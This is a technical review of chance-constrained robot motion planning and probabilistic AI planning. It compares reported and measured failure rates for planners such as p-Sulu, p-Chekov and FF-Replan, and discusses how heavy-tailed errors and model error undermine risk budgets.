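Ono, Williams and Blackmore built the p-Sulu Planner, which takes a list of goals with deadlines and risk budgets and computes a path and a schedule. It optimizes how each risk budget is divided together with the path. They compared its path-planning component with a method that divides the budget equally, using a 1% budget in 100 simulated scenes, each with a randomly placed obstacle. They scored each path by how hard the vehicle had to accelerate.

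| Method | Failure rate | Average cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized shares, with corrections on the way | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Optimized shares, without corrections | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

Optimizing the shares reduced the average cost by 7–8% and reduced the cost in every scene. It also took 60 to 130 times as long, although the paper's text describes the difference as a factor of two. The failure rate was 44 times as high as with equal shares, so part of the cost reduction comes from taking more risk. A fairer comparison would raise the equal-shares planner's risk budget until that planner also failed about 1% of the time.

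On a simpler version of the problem, they also tested a planner that minimizes expected cost with a fixed penalty for hitting the obstacle. With a penalty of 100, the chance of a collision ranged from 0.9% to 12%, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 10, some paths went straight through the obstacle. These results support their objection to fixed penalties.

The first larger test simulated a small passenger aircraft, based on a Boeing concept, flying between two airports in Massachusetts. The planner had to keep the chance of missing a runway or airport within 10%, the chance of missing a scenic area within another 10%, and the chance of entering a no-fly zone within 0.01%. On three trips, the measured rates were about 9%, 8–9% and 0.003%. The plans took one to seven minutes to compute and needed 11–14% more fuel than those of a planner that ignored uncertainty, whose aircraft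 entered a no-fly zone in 23–37% of runs.

The second test simulated a Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. The planner had a risk budget of 0.5% for leaving the cone in which the spacecraft's laser navigation works, and another 0.5% for missing a required position. The measured failure rates were 0.24% and 0.29%, and planning took 11 seconds. The plan used 11.9 kg less fuel than a standard approach through the middle of the cone.

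However, the standard approach had a failure rate below one in a million. The new plan saves 11.9 kg of fuel but raises the chance of failure to about 0.5%, which is worthwhile only if a failed approach is less harmful than losing about 2.2 tonnes of fuel. A failure isn't necessarily a collision, but it could still end the docking attempt. Neither of these larger tests included a planner that divides the risk budget equally.

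### Landings on Mars and the Moon

The landing planner by Ono, Pavone and colleagues puts the same penalty on a failure at every step, rather than setting shares of the risk budget in advance. The plan therefore takes risk wherever that saves the most.

The simulated Mars lander could correct its course by up to 3 km as it entered the atmosphere, 20 metres during its powered descent and 6 metres to avoid rocks. Tightening the risk budget from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the computed risk from 0.016% to 0.0094% and added only 72 cm of driving. In 40 tests with randomly placed science targets, planning took about three minutes on average.

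In the simulated Moon landing, the planner had a risk budget of 10% and could choose among routes from Earth. A journey of up to 100 days allowed a steeper arrival than one of up to 10 days, which made the landing point more predictable. The expected drive to two science targets fell from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

The Mars risks are the planner's own calculations rather than failure rates from separate simulated landings, and the paper gives no failure rate for the Moon. It also doesn't compare either landing plan with one that divides the risk budget equally.

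### Robot arms that exceeded their budgets

Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019), in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, tested a planner called p-Chekov on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The planner first finds a path that would avoid every obstacle if there were no noise, then estimates the collision risk at points along it. Where the risk at a point exceeds its share of the risk budget, the planner moves the path away from obstacles and gives that point some of the other points' unused risk. Once every point is within its share, a version of iterative risk allocation tries to shorten the path.

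The tests covered 500 tasks at a table with a pole on it and 500 at a table with a container. Each plan was simulated 100 times. In some tests the robot measured all its joints. In others it observed only the position and angle of its hand, as a camera might, so its estimate of the arm's position became less certain as it moved.

| Scene and observations | Budget | Collisions when planning ignores noise | Collisions with p-Chekov | Planning time with p-Chekov |
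|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, all joints | 5% | 33.8% | 7.6% | 6 s |
| Container, all joints | 5% | 66.8% | 36.8% | 20 s |
| Pole, hand only | 10% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 24 s |
| Container, hand only | 10% | 67.0% | 53.1% | 50 s |

P-Chekov greatly reduced collisions but exceeded its budget in all four tests. Changing the budget had little effect on the collision rate. In the pole scene with all joints measured, the rate was 7.7% with a 10% budget and 7.6% with a 5% budget.

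The average collision rate was 7.7%, below the 10% budget, but almost no task had a rate near that average. About 92% of the plans met the limit and collided in 0.02% of runs, while the others collided in 87% of runs. Dai and colleagues counted a plan as meeting the limit if its collision rate was at most 1.5 times the budget, because 100 runs are too few to measure the rate precisely.

Many of the failed tasks started or ended very close to an obstacle, so there may have been no acceptable plan. P-Chekov returned a plan anyway, and sometimes moved the arm away from one obstacle and into another. Dai and colleagues then removed the tasks with a risky start or end. With all joints measured and a 5% risk budget, the collision rate fell to 1.6% for the pole and 6.1% for the container.

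The final reallocation shortened paths by 2–6%. This understates the gain over equal shares, because the planner had already moved some risk between points.

They also trained a neural network on 60,000 examples to estimate collision risks. With only the hand observed and the risky tasks removed, the network cut the average planning time from 19 to 9 seconds for the pole and from 31 to 10 seconds for the container. The collision rates were similar, at 11.8% for the pole and 18.5% for the container, but still above the 10% budget.

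### Why the failure rate is usually below the budget

In the other tests, plans with divided budgets failed less often than their budgets allowed. In the path-planning test by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, the budget was 10% but the planner calculated a risk of 8.70%, mainly because the available plans don't cover every level of risk. The measured failure rate was only 8.05%, because the planner counts a vehicle twice if it drifts into an obstacle and is still there at the next step.

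The shape of an obstacle can also make a planner too cautious. To steer a vehicle past a rectangular building, a planner may require it to stay on the outer side of a straight line along one wall. The planner then counts any crossing of that line as a collision, even beyond the corner of the building, where there is nothing to hit.

This caution raises a plan's cost most when it rules out a whole route. In an indoor test of the p-Sulu Planner, a 10% risk budget allowed a route through a narrow gap at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% budget, the planner went round the obstacle at a cost of 3.64. A planner that overestimates the risk of such a gap can therefore triple the cost unnecessarily.

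### Who bears the risk

Risk allocation concentrates danger where taking risk improves the plan most. In the race car example, the corner gets 0.92% of the total 1% risk. Over 100 races, the chance of at least one crash at the corner is 60%, and the chance at each of the other points is about 2%. If the risk were divided equally, the chance at the corner would be 18%. The budget limits the total risk in each race but allows nearly all of it to fall on a marshal standing behind the wall at the corner.

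The same can happen when several vehicles share a budget. *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk* (Ono, 2012) explains that a system performs better if it gives more risk to the vehicle that benefits most from it. Ono's method works like a market. Each vehicle calculates how much risk it would use at a given price, and the price changes until the total matches the budget. But if one air taxi can save a lot of fuel by flying close to a storm, its passengers bear most of the fleet's risk, and nobody compensates them.

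This is the reverse of Kosonen's example, in which the shot fired over a crowd kept the risk to each person within a limit but not the total risk.

A designer can prevent both problems by combining the total budget with a limit for each person or place. Limiting the risk at the corner to 0.5% would raise the margin there from 118 to 129 cm and delay the car slightly. The aircraft in the p-Sulu test had separate budgets of this kind, so the planner couldn't increase the risk of entering a no-fly zone to make the scenic areas easier to reach. But these budgets protect the passengers only against dangers that someone has listed separately.

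### How much depends on the planner's own model

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations that use the planner's assumptions about noise. The tests of the underwater vehicle, the p-Sulu Planner and the landing planner's paths drew errors from the same Gaussian distributions the planners used, so they checked only the planners' approximations.

Some of the simulations also simplify movement. The p-Sulu Planner applies its limits only at separate moments, and one of its paths appears to cut across an obstacle between two of them. The measured failure rate evidently doesn't include such crossings. Dai and colleagues did check for collisions between points. When the robot observed only its hand, 10–11% of plans met the risk limit at the points but exceeded it once collisions between them were counted.

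These studies provide limited evidence from real machines. Ono and Williams tested their risk allocation only in simulation, although the ordinary path planner inside their algorithm had already run on a real underwater mission. Dai and colleagues say that p-Chekov needs experiments on real robots with raw sensor data before anyone deploys it.

Some recent planners still divide the risk budget into equal shares. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) calls this "the standard approximation", and *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* also uses equal shares. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) instead divides the budget while the controller is running.

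Other work deals with learned or unknown models. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies chance constraints to learning-based planning around other road users or robots. It represents the future as a tree of mutually exclusive outcomes, so adding the risks on different branches gives the exact total, and the planner overcounts risk only when it adds across time steps. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) enlarges every obstacle by the same bound on the prediction error. An ordinary planner can then find the path, but it can't use a smaller margin at the corner where that would save the most time.

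In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) used a test that depends less on the planner's own model. A simulated robot drove 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians, whose movement rules the planner didn't know. The corridor had no landmarks, so the robot also became less certain of its own position. In the most crowded scenes, their planner's success rate was nearly 28% better than that of established methods. They also proposed comparing each predicted collision probability with what happens in the simulation, for instance by averaging the squared differences. This can reveal wrong risk estimates even in a planner that rarely crashes.

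## What happens when errors are not Gaussian or an event is not in the model

Most of the tests so far drew their errors from the same bell curve that the planner used to set its margins. Large errors can be far more common in practice, for instance when a wheel slips on wet concrete. An error distribution has heavy tails if the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

A standard example is the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, doubling the margin cuts the risk by a factor of only about eight. With Gaussian errors, doubling the robot's 23 cm margin from the wall cuts its risk by a factor of about 6,000.

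Suppose the robot's errors follow this t distribution with the same standard deviation of 10 cm. If it keeps a margin of z standard deviations, its chance of hitting the wall is

1/2 − (1/π) × (arctan z + z/(1 + z²))

| Risk budget | Gaussian margin | Failure rate with heavy tails | Margin that heavy tails require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 cm | 3.3% | 14 cm |
| 1% | 23 cm | 1.4% | 26 cm |
| 0.1% | 31 cm | 0.64% | 59 cm |
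| One in a million | 48 cm | 0.19% | 6 m |

With a 5% risk budget, the robot hits the wall less often than planned, because a distribution with more huge errors than a Gaussian but the same variance has fewer medium ones. With a budget of one in a million, it hits the wall about 1,900 times as often as planned. Tightening the budget from 0.1% to one in a million reduces the probability of hitting the wall by a factor of only 3.4, instead of the planned 1,000.

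A common justification for assuming Gaussian errors is the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent errors tends towards a Gaussian distribution. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) relies on it for a simulated robot arm. But the sum approaches a Gaussian much more slowly in the tails than in the middle. If the robot's position error is the sum of 100 independent errors with these heavy tails, a margin set for a one-in-a-million chance of failure still fails more than 200 times as often as planned, because a single huge error can outweigh the other 99.

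Tails this heavy are easy to detect. About one error in 530 would exceed 48 cm towards the wall, so a log of 1,600 errors would very probably contain one. A rarer fault that causes a huge error once in 100,000 steps would probably not appear in the log, but it would still exceed a risk budget of one in a million.

### Margins that hold for any distribution

Cantelli's inequality limits the risk without assuming a shape. For any error ξ with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ,

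P(ξ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

To keep the risk within δ, the robot needs a margin of kσ with k = √((1 − δ)/δ). For a 1% budget, k is 9.95, so the margin grows from 23 cm to about 1 m. The margin is 3.2 m for a 0.1% budget and 100 m for a budget of one in a million.

Cantelli's inequality has to hold for some very odd distributions. In the worst one for a 1% budget, 99% of errors are 1 cm in the direction away from the wall and the other 1% are almost a metre towards it. Yan, Goulart and Cannon note in *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* that such bounds are tight only for specific distributions and otherwise too cautious. Their controller uses Chebyshev's inequality, a two-sided relative of Cantelli's, and reduces the excess caution by adjusting, as it runs, how strongly it corrects errors. It also gives less weight to violations further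 in the future, which lets it limit their weighted total over unlimited time even if disturbances have no maximum size.

A distributionally robust constraint requires the limit to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. A moment set contains all distributions with a given average and variance. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that for a single linear limit, this set gives the same factor, √((1 − δ)/δ), and a convex problem. Replacing the chance constraint with CVaR makes the plan no more cautious in this case, because the set already contains extreme distributions.

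Information about the distribution's shape narrows the set of possible distributions. If the distribution has a single peak, the margin for a 1% risk budget falls from 1 m to 66 cm. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a power grid example with two wind farms in which an assumption about shape consistently lowered the cost of the plan.

Moment sets assume that the planner has the right average and variance. An estimated variance is usually too low when errors have heavy tails, because most samples miss the rare errors that contribute much of the variance. Some versions allow for this by letting the average vary within a region and setting only an upper limit on the variance.

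### Sets built around the data

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded data. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

Suppose the robot has logged 1,000 errors and the ball has a radius of 1 mm. An imaginary opponent may then shift the logged errors by a total of 1,000 × 1 mm = 1 m. A 1% budget allows ten errors to reach the wall, so the opponent does best by pushing the largest ones. The robot is safe if moving the ten largest errors to the wall would take at least 1 m in total, or 10 cm each on average. If the logged errors follow a bell curve, the ten largest average about 27 cm, so the robot needs a margin of about 37 cm.

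With a 0.1% budget, the opponent can add the whole metre to the largest error, and the margin grows to about 1.3 m. The extra margin is the radius divided by the budget δ, so even a tiny radius adds a large margin when δ is small.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) uses the same idea to check a path. It sorts the robot's possible positions by their distance from the obstacles and moves probability into the obstacles to find the worst case. It first tries a faster test, using a region that contains the robot with the required probability under every distribution in the ball. If this region touches no obstacle, the position is safe.

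The guarantee holds only if the real distribution lies inside the ball, so the radius has to be large enough. Küçükyavuz and Jiang say that moment sets are more conservative than Wasserstein balls when plenty of data are available. But Wasserstein problems are harder to solve, and in some tests good solvers were still far from a proven optimum after an hour.

### Allowing for luck in the samples

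A planner can also estimate a plan's risk by counting failures in random samples, provided that it allows for sampling error. If it draws 100 samples and accepts any plan that fails in five or fewer, a plan with a real risk somewhat above 5% passes about half the time. Brudermüller and colleagues set a lower threshold, so that a plan whose real risk exceeds the budget has at most a 5% chance of passing. For a risk budget of 5%, this allows one failure in 100 samples or 38 in 1,000.

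They computed 100,000 plans for each setting and tested each plan on 10,000 new samples. With a 5% budget, the average collision rate was 2.2% for plans based on 100 samples and 3.9% for plans based on 1,000. Across all budgets, between 3% and 8% of plans exceeded their limit. This share isn't always below 5% because the optimizer chooses a plan that suits its samples, while the proof assumes that the plan doesn't depend on them. Checking the plan on fresh samples restores the guarantee, but repeating the check until some plan passes weakens it again.

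The method doesn't require Gaussian errors, but the planner still has to draw its samples from the right distribution. When an obstacle's position came from a mixture of three separate clusters, the average collision rates were 2.6%, 8.6% and 16.4% for limits of 5%, 10% and 20%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors without estimating their distribution. The robot records n errors of its predictor, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as its margin. The next error exceeds this margin with probability at most δ, however heavy the tails are.

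For a 1% risk budget, the robot needs at least 99 past errors, and with exactly 99 it uses the largest as its margin. A 0.1% budget requires at least 999 errors, and a one-in-a-million budget requires at least 999,999. The guarantee holds only on average over the possible sets of recorded errors. With 99 errors and a continuous distribution, there is a 37% chance that the margin's real risk is above 1%.

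The method assumes that the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, so that any order of the errors is equally likely. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of protection depends on how far the distribution of errors changes. If no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, a 0.1% risk can rise to at most 1.1%, which is eleven times the budget. A change that doesn't affect the errors, such as starting further from the obstacles, doesn't reduce the protection.

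When a robot moves through a crowd, it affects how people move and therefore the errors in its predictions of their movements. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a margin based on people's earlier movements loses its guarantee when they react to a new plan. The paper proposes simulating how people would respond to each plan and recomputing the margin, so the method depends on a good simulation.

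Adaptive conformal prediction instead widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success. The miss rate approaches the target over time, but the warm-up can be long. After several misses in a row, the method can also require complete certainty, which no finite margin provides. *CoCoNav* (2026) found that this happened repeatedly in tests with changed conditions. Two alternatives that kept the margin finite succeeded in every simulated run through a crowd of eight pedestrians.

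*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims for a 10% miss rate but reports that the rate can temporarily go higher in unfamiliar scenes. Its planner also trims the uncertainty regions for navigation, which removes the formal guarantee. A planner that keeps the full regions may find no path. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, the guarantee covers only the plans the planner returns, and the planner may return none even when a safe path exists.

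### Events missing from the model

All these methods concern the size of errors that somebody has thought to measure, but a margin for sensor noise offers little protection against an obstacle that isn't on the map. *MoMa-NMP* (2026) describes this problem on a real wheeled robot with an arm. Some planners mapped obstacles from one partial scan that missed their hidden parts, so a planned path could go straight through those parts. Replanning increased the number of collisions. The robot has to delete scanned points close to itself so that it doesn't treat its own body as an obstacle, and this sometimes deleted parts of real obstacles nearby.

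Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for such cases. If X is a failure and A means that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The planner calculates only P(X | A), the probability of failure if its model is right. Suppose this is one in a million, the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the robot fails in 1% of runs when the model is wrong. The total probability of failure is then about 11 in a million, or one failure in 91,000 runs, and ten of those 11 failures happen when the model is wrong. The same 0.1% chance of a wrong model makes almost no difference to the total for a plan with a calculated risk of 1%.

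Widening the margin from 48 to 60 cm reduces the calculated risk to one in a billion, but the total risk only falls from 11 to 10 in a million. An emergency brake that works without the planner's map could reduce the total much more. If it cut the failure rate under a wrong model from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall to 2 in a million, even with the 48 cm margin.

The 0.1% figure may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

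Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero and the model behind it is wrong, the real risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that doubt about the model never disappears, but a second, independent argument for safety reduces it.

### Promised and measured failure rates

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an omission can matter. It simulates a car parking between two others with a 20% risk budget, where both the parked cars' positions and the moving car's path are uncertain. The simulation runs each planner's path 1,000 times.

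| Planner | Errors it considers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| SCORA, their new planner | Both | 15.5% |
| ε-opt | Parked cars' positions | 22.8% |
| p-Chekov, extended | Both | 59.1% |
| p-Chekov | Moving car's path | 93.0% |

Both versions of p-Chekov reported meeting the budget. The extended version had the right error model, so ignorance of the parked cars' positions can't explain its result. Dawson and colleagues think the likely cause is that it estimates risk from only three sample points, which can produce a serious underestimate. Ord and colleagues would call this a calculation error.

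In a second simulation, a mobile robot arm was allowed a 5% chance of collision. SCORA collided in 0.7% of 1,000 runs and ε-opt in 5.1%, which is too close to the limit to show a violation. SCORA's path was 12% worse than ε-opt's on the planning objective.

In 2018, Dai and colleagues tested p-Chekov in the same pole and container scenes as in their later work, with a 10% limit on collision risk. The arm collided in 11.4% of runs with the pole and 16.5% with the container. Again, the averages combined two very different groups of plans. Those that met the limit collided in about 0.1% of runs, and the others in about 88%.

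When a planner replans as it moves, collisions are often rarer than its risk limit allows. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which they were much rarer. Brudermüller and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each of three settings and saw no collisions with risk limits of up to 5%. Their planner considers risks several seconds ahead but carries out only the first part of each plan, so it avoids many dangers before they arrive.

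They also tested it on a real robot arm that had to cross a conveyor belt without hitting a moving box. Very few of the 70 runs at each budget ended in a collision, even with very high budgets. The arm collided less often with a 20% budget than with a 10% one, which they attribute to the small number of runs. The belt changed direction at random with the same probabilities that the planner used, so the experiment tested the planner's speed and control on real equipment more than its model of uncertainty.

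Other recent tests on real robots give less information about failure rates. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) makes a qualitative comparison using a small wheeled robot, which hit moving obstacles when its controller ignored prediction errors and avoided them with two methods that allowed for those errors. With a planning horizon of 12 steps, none of ten trials ended in a collision, but four ran out of time. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) proves a limit on the total risk over all planning cycles and demonstrates the method on a real robot arm moving around a person's arms.

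### Which budgets data can support

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The limit is about 4% for 70 runs and 26% for ten. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

| Risk budget | Runs needed without a failure | Time at 100 runs a day |
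|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than a day |
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 82 years |

A laboratory can therefore check risk budgets of 1% or more, and a determined team can check budgets as low as 0.1%. A fleet of 1,000 robots could complete 3 million runs in a month, but those runs would be a valid test only if the software and surroundings stayed the same and the robots didn't share a fault that didn't arise under that month's conditions.

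Tests can support a smaller budget if the team also trusts its model. In the example with a 0.1% chance of a wrong model, 300 runs without a failure would reduce that chance to about 0.005%, and the total risk would fall from 11 to about 1.5 in a million. This calculation assumes that a wrong model causes a failure in 1% of runs, including the test runs. If the model is wrong only about something that never comes up in the tests, such as a glass door that the sensors can't see, the 300 runs don't reduce the chance of that error.

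## Planning competitions won by ignoring unlikely outcomes

A planner given the exact probability of every result can sometimes do well by ignoring those probabilities. The best-known evidence comes from the International Planning Competition, where research groups run their planning programs on problems they haven't seen before. In 2004 the competition added a track for actions with uncertain results, and the winner, FF-Replan, ignored the uncertainty.

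### The 2004 problems

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005), by the organizers Younes, Littman and colleagues, describes 20 problems from eight domains, or families of problems. The planner sent each action to a server that simulated the world, drew the result at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 runs of a problem. A run's score was the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of the actions. In problems without action costs, the goal was worth 500 points.

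Two of the domains were classic planning problems with noise added. In Blocksworld, the planner builds towers of blocks, and a block has a 25% chance of slipping onto the table each time the planner picks it up or puts it down. In Boxworld, the planner delivers boxes by truck and plane, and a truck has a 20% chance of ending up in the wrong city. After either failure, the planner can try again.

The organizers designed several other domains to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty and replan when something goes wrong. Some contain dead ends, states from which the planner can no longer reach the goal.

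- In exploding Blocksworld, a block that hasn't yet gone off has a 30% chance of exploding when the planner puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. Unstacking seven blocks onto the table destroys the table with a probability of 92%. A careful planner first sets off blocks on top of others that it doesn't need, which gives a 49% chance of success in the competition problem.
- In Tireworld, each move has a 15% chance of causing a flat tire. The shortest route takes nine moves, and a car that doesn't collect spares completes it with a probability of 0.85⁹, or 23%. The best strategy makes detours to pick up spares and succeeds 57% of the time.
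- In Towers of Hanoise, the planner moves disks between pegs, one or two at a time, and may lose them for good. It succeeds 62% of the time if it switches from single to double moves at the right point, but only 39% of the time if it always moves one disk and 37% if it always moves two.

However, 14 of the 20 problems came from Blocksworld and Boxworld.

### How FF-Replan works

FF-Replan relies on FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the procedure:

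1. Determinize the problem, so that every action has a certain result.
2. Use FF to find a plan from the current state to the goal.
3. Store the planned action for each state along the way.
4. Carry out the action stored for the current state and observe what happens.
5. If the new state has a stored action, go back to step 4. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The version that won in 2004 kept only the likeliest result of each action. In its model of Tireworld, cars never get flat tires.

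A later version turns every possible result into a separate action. Driving, for example, becomes two actions, "drive and arrive safely" and "drive and get a flat", and the planner picks the one that suits its plan. This is extremely optimistic, because the planner acts as if it could choose the outcome. Unlike probability discounting, which ignores improbable gains, it treats an improbable gain as certain if the plan depends on it, though it still ignores improbable harms.

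Keeping every result guarantees that the determinized problem has a solution whenever some sequence of actions could reach the goal, however improbably. Keeping only the most likely result doesn't guarantee this. In Zeno Travel, another 2004 domain, an attempt to board a plane succeeds only one time in 20. A failed attempt changes nothing, so the planner only has to keep trying. But because the most likely result of an attempt is that nothing happens, the 2004 winner treated boarding as impossible.

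### Results in 2004 and 2006

The table shows how many runs reached the goal in the 2004 competition. Yoon and colleagues tested the all-results version afterward. mGPT, the official runner-up, does use the probabilities.

| Domain | Runs | FF-Replan, likeliest result | FF-Replan, all results | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 270 | 210 | 270 | 120 |
| Boxworld | 150 | 150 | 150 | 30 |
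| Exploding Blocksworld | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld | 30 | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tireworld | 30 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Tireworld with a repair service | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 30 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Zeno Travel | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Blocksworld and Boxworld, the winner reached the goal in 360 of 420 runs, compared with 150 for mGPT. In the other six problems, it reached the goal in 54 of 180 runs, compared with 106 for mGPT. Thirty of the winner's 54 successes were in the version of Tireworld with a repair service, where a call costs as much as the goal is worth, so giving up would have been better. In ordinary Tireworld, the winner succeeded in 7 of 30 runs, almost exactly the 23% that the organizers had calculated for a planner that ignores flat tires.

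The mix of problems decided the winner. The organizers also published a ranking that left out Blocksworld and Boxworld. FF-Replan did much worse in that ranking, and a planner from the University of Massachusetts came first, though a server bug had let that planner carry out impossible actions in Tireworld.

The 2006 competition had nine domains with 15 problems each. The official winner was FPG, a planner that learns a policy by trial and error. Yoon and colleagues ran both versions of FF-Replan on the same problems and got these success rates:

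| Domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan, likeliest result | FF-Replan, all results | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 77% | 86% | 63% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Random | No | 73% | 100% | 65% |
| Zeno Travel | No | 7% | 100% | 27% |
| Drive | Yes | 0% | 71% | 56% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 0% | 54% | 23% |
| Schedule | Yes | 0% | 51% | 54% |
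| Tireworld | Yes | 69% | 82% | 75% |

On average, the all-results version succeeded in 77% of runs, FPG in 54% and the likeliest-result version in 41%. I find the all-results version's lead in domains with dead ends more surprising than its overall lead. Yoon and colleagues examined two of these domains and found that the exploding Blocksworld problems were much easier than in 2004, and that many Tireworld problems didn't require a careful choice of route. In those that did, FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky.

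Its plans were also wasteful. It averaged 588 actions in a successful run of Pitchcatch, compared with 20 for FPG. In Blocksworld it took 73 actions, while another entrant, FOALP, solved every problem with about 37.

### When a planner needs the probabilities

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) identified the problems that a replanner can't handle well, which they call probabilistically interesting. According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, such a problem has more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choice of action affects the probability of taking each. It also has a dead end that the planner can make less likely by choosing a different action, though either action might still lead to the goal.

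Ordinary Blocksworld fails the last condition because it has no dead ends. A problem where every route is equally dangerous also fails it, because knowing the danger wouldn't help.

Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work. Climbing down without the ladder is quicker but has a 40% chance of ending in a broken neck. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down, because a safe descent is the most likely result and also the quickest way to the goal.

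One possible repair is to keep every result as a separate action but give each a weight of −ln p, where p is its probability. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the single most likely course of events. Calling for help then has a weight of 0 and climbing has a weight of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the planner calls for help.

But this rule is based on only one course of events and leaves out the chance to recover. Suppose the person could also throw a rope to a hook, which works one time in ten, and could try as often as necessary. If nobody is around to help, the rope is the safe choice. Under the rule, the rope has a cost of −ln 0.1 = 2.3, and a planner would still choose climbing.

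### The triangle tire problem

The triangle tire problem has two routes to the goal. The short road runs along one side of a triangle and has no spare tires. The long road follows the other two sides and has a spare at every stop, so the driver can repair any flat and is certain to arrive.

Suppose the short road takes 2n moves in a problem of size n, the long road takes 4n, and each move has a probability p of causing a flat. A flat on arrival at the goal doesn't matter, so the chance of success on the short road is

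(1 − p)²ⁿ⁻¹

| Size | Moves on the short road | Success if p = 15% | Success if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 44% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.6% | 1 in 524,288 |
| 17 | 34 | 0.5% | 1 in 8.6 billion |

FF-Replan takes the short road at every problem size. The −ln p rule doesn't help, because it compares only the probabilities of finishing each road without a flat and doesn't account for the spares. The short road is more likely to be finished without a flat because it takes 2n moves instead of 4n.

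Yoon, Ruml and colleagues ran this problem 30 times at each of three sizes in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*. FF-Replan reached the goal 15 times at size 1 and never at sizes 10 and 17, as the formula predicts for p = 50%. On the roof it succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, close to the expected 60%.

### Planning in hindsight

Hindsight planning keeps FF's speed but brings the probabilities back by sampling. At each step, the planner does the following:

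1. It draws a number of possible futures, each of which fixes in advance how every action will turn out.
2. For each action it could take now, it uses FF to plan the rest of the way in every future.
3. It chooses the action that leads to the goal in the most futures, and prefers shorter plans in a tie.

On the roof, climbing fails in about 40% of the futures and calling for help fails in none, so the planner calls for help. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues used 20 futures in their tests. Their original hindsight planner solved the triangle tire problem every time at size 1, but in only 6 of 30 runs at size 10 and never at size 17, because it needed too much computation. An improved version succeeded in all 30 runs at all three sizes.

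Much of the extra speed comes from evaluating only actions that begin a plan in at least one sampled future. In some domains this eliminates up to 90% of the actions, but it can also eliminate the best one. Suppose there are ten shortcuts, each with an independent 50% chance of reaching the goal immediately and a 50% chance of a dead end, and a safe road that takes one step longer. In 1,023 of every 1,024 futures at least one shortcut works, and FF, which is given the outcomes in advance, takes it. With 20 sampled futures, the planner would evaluate the safe road only about 2% of the time.

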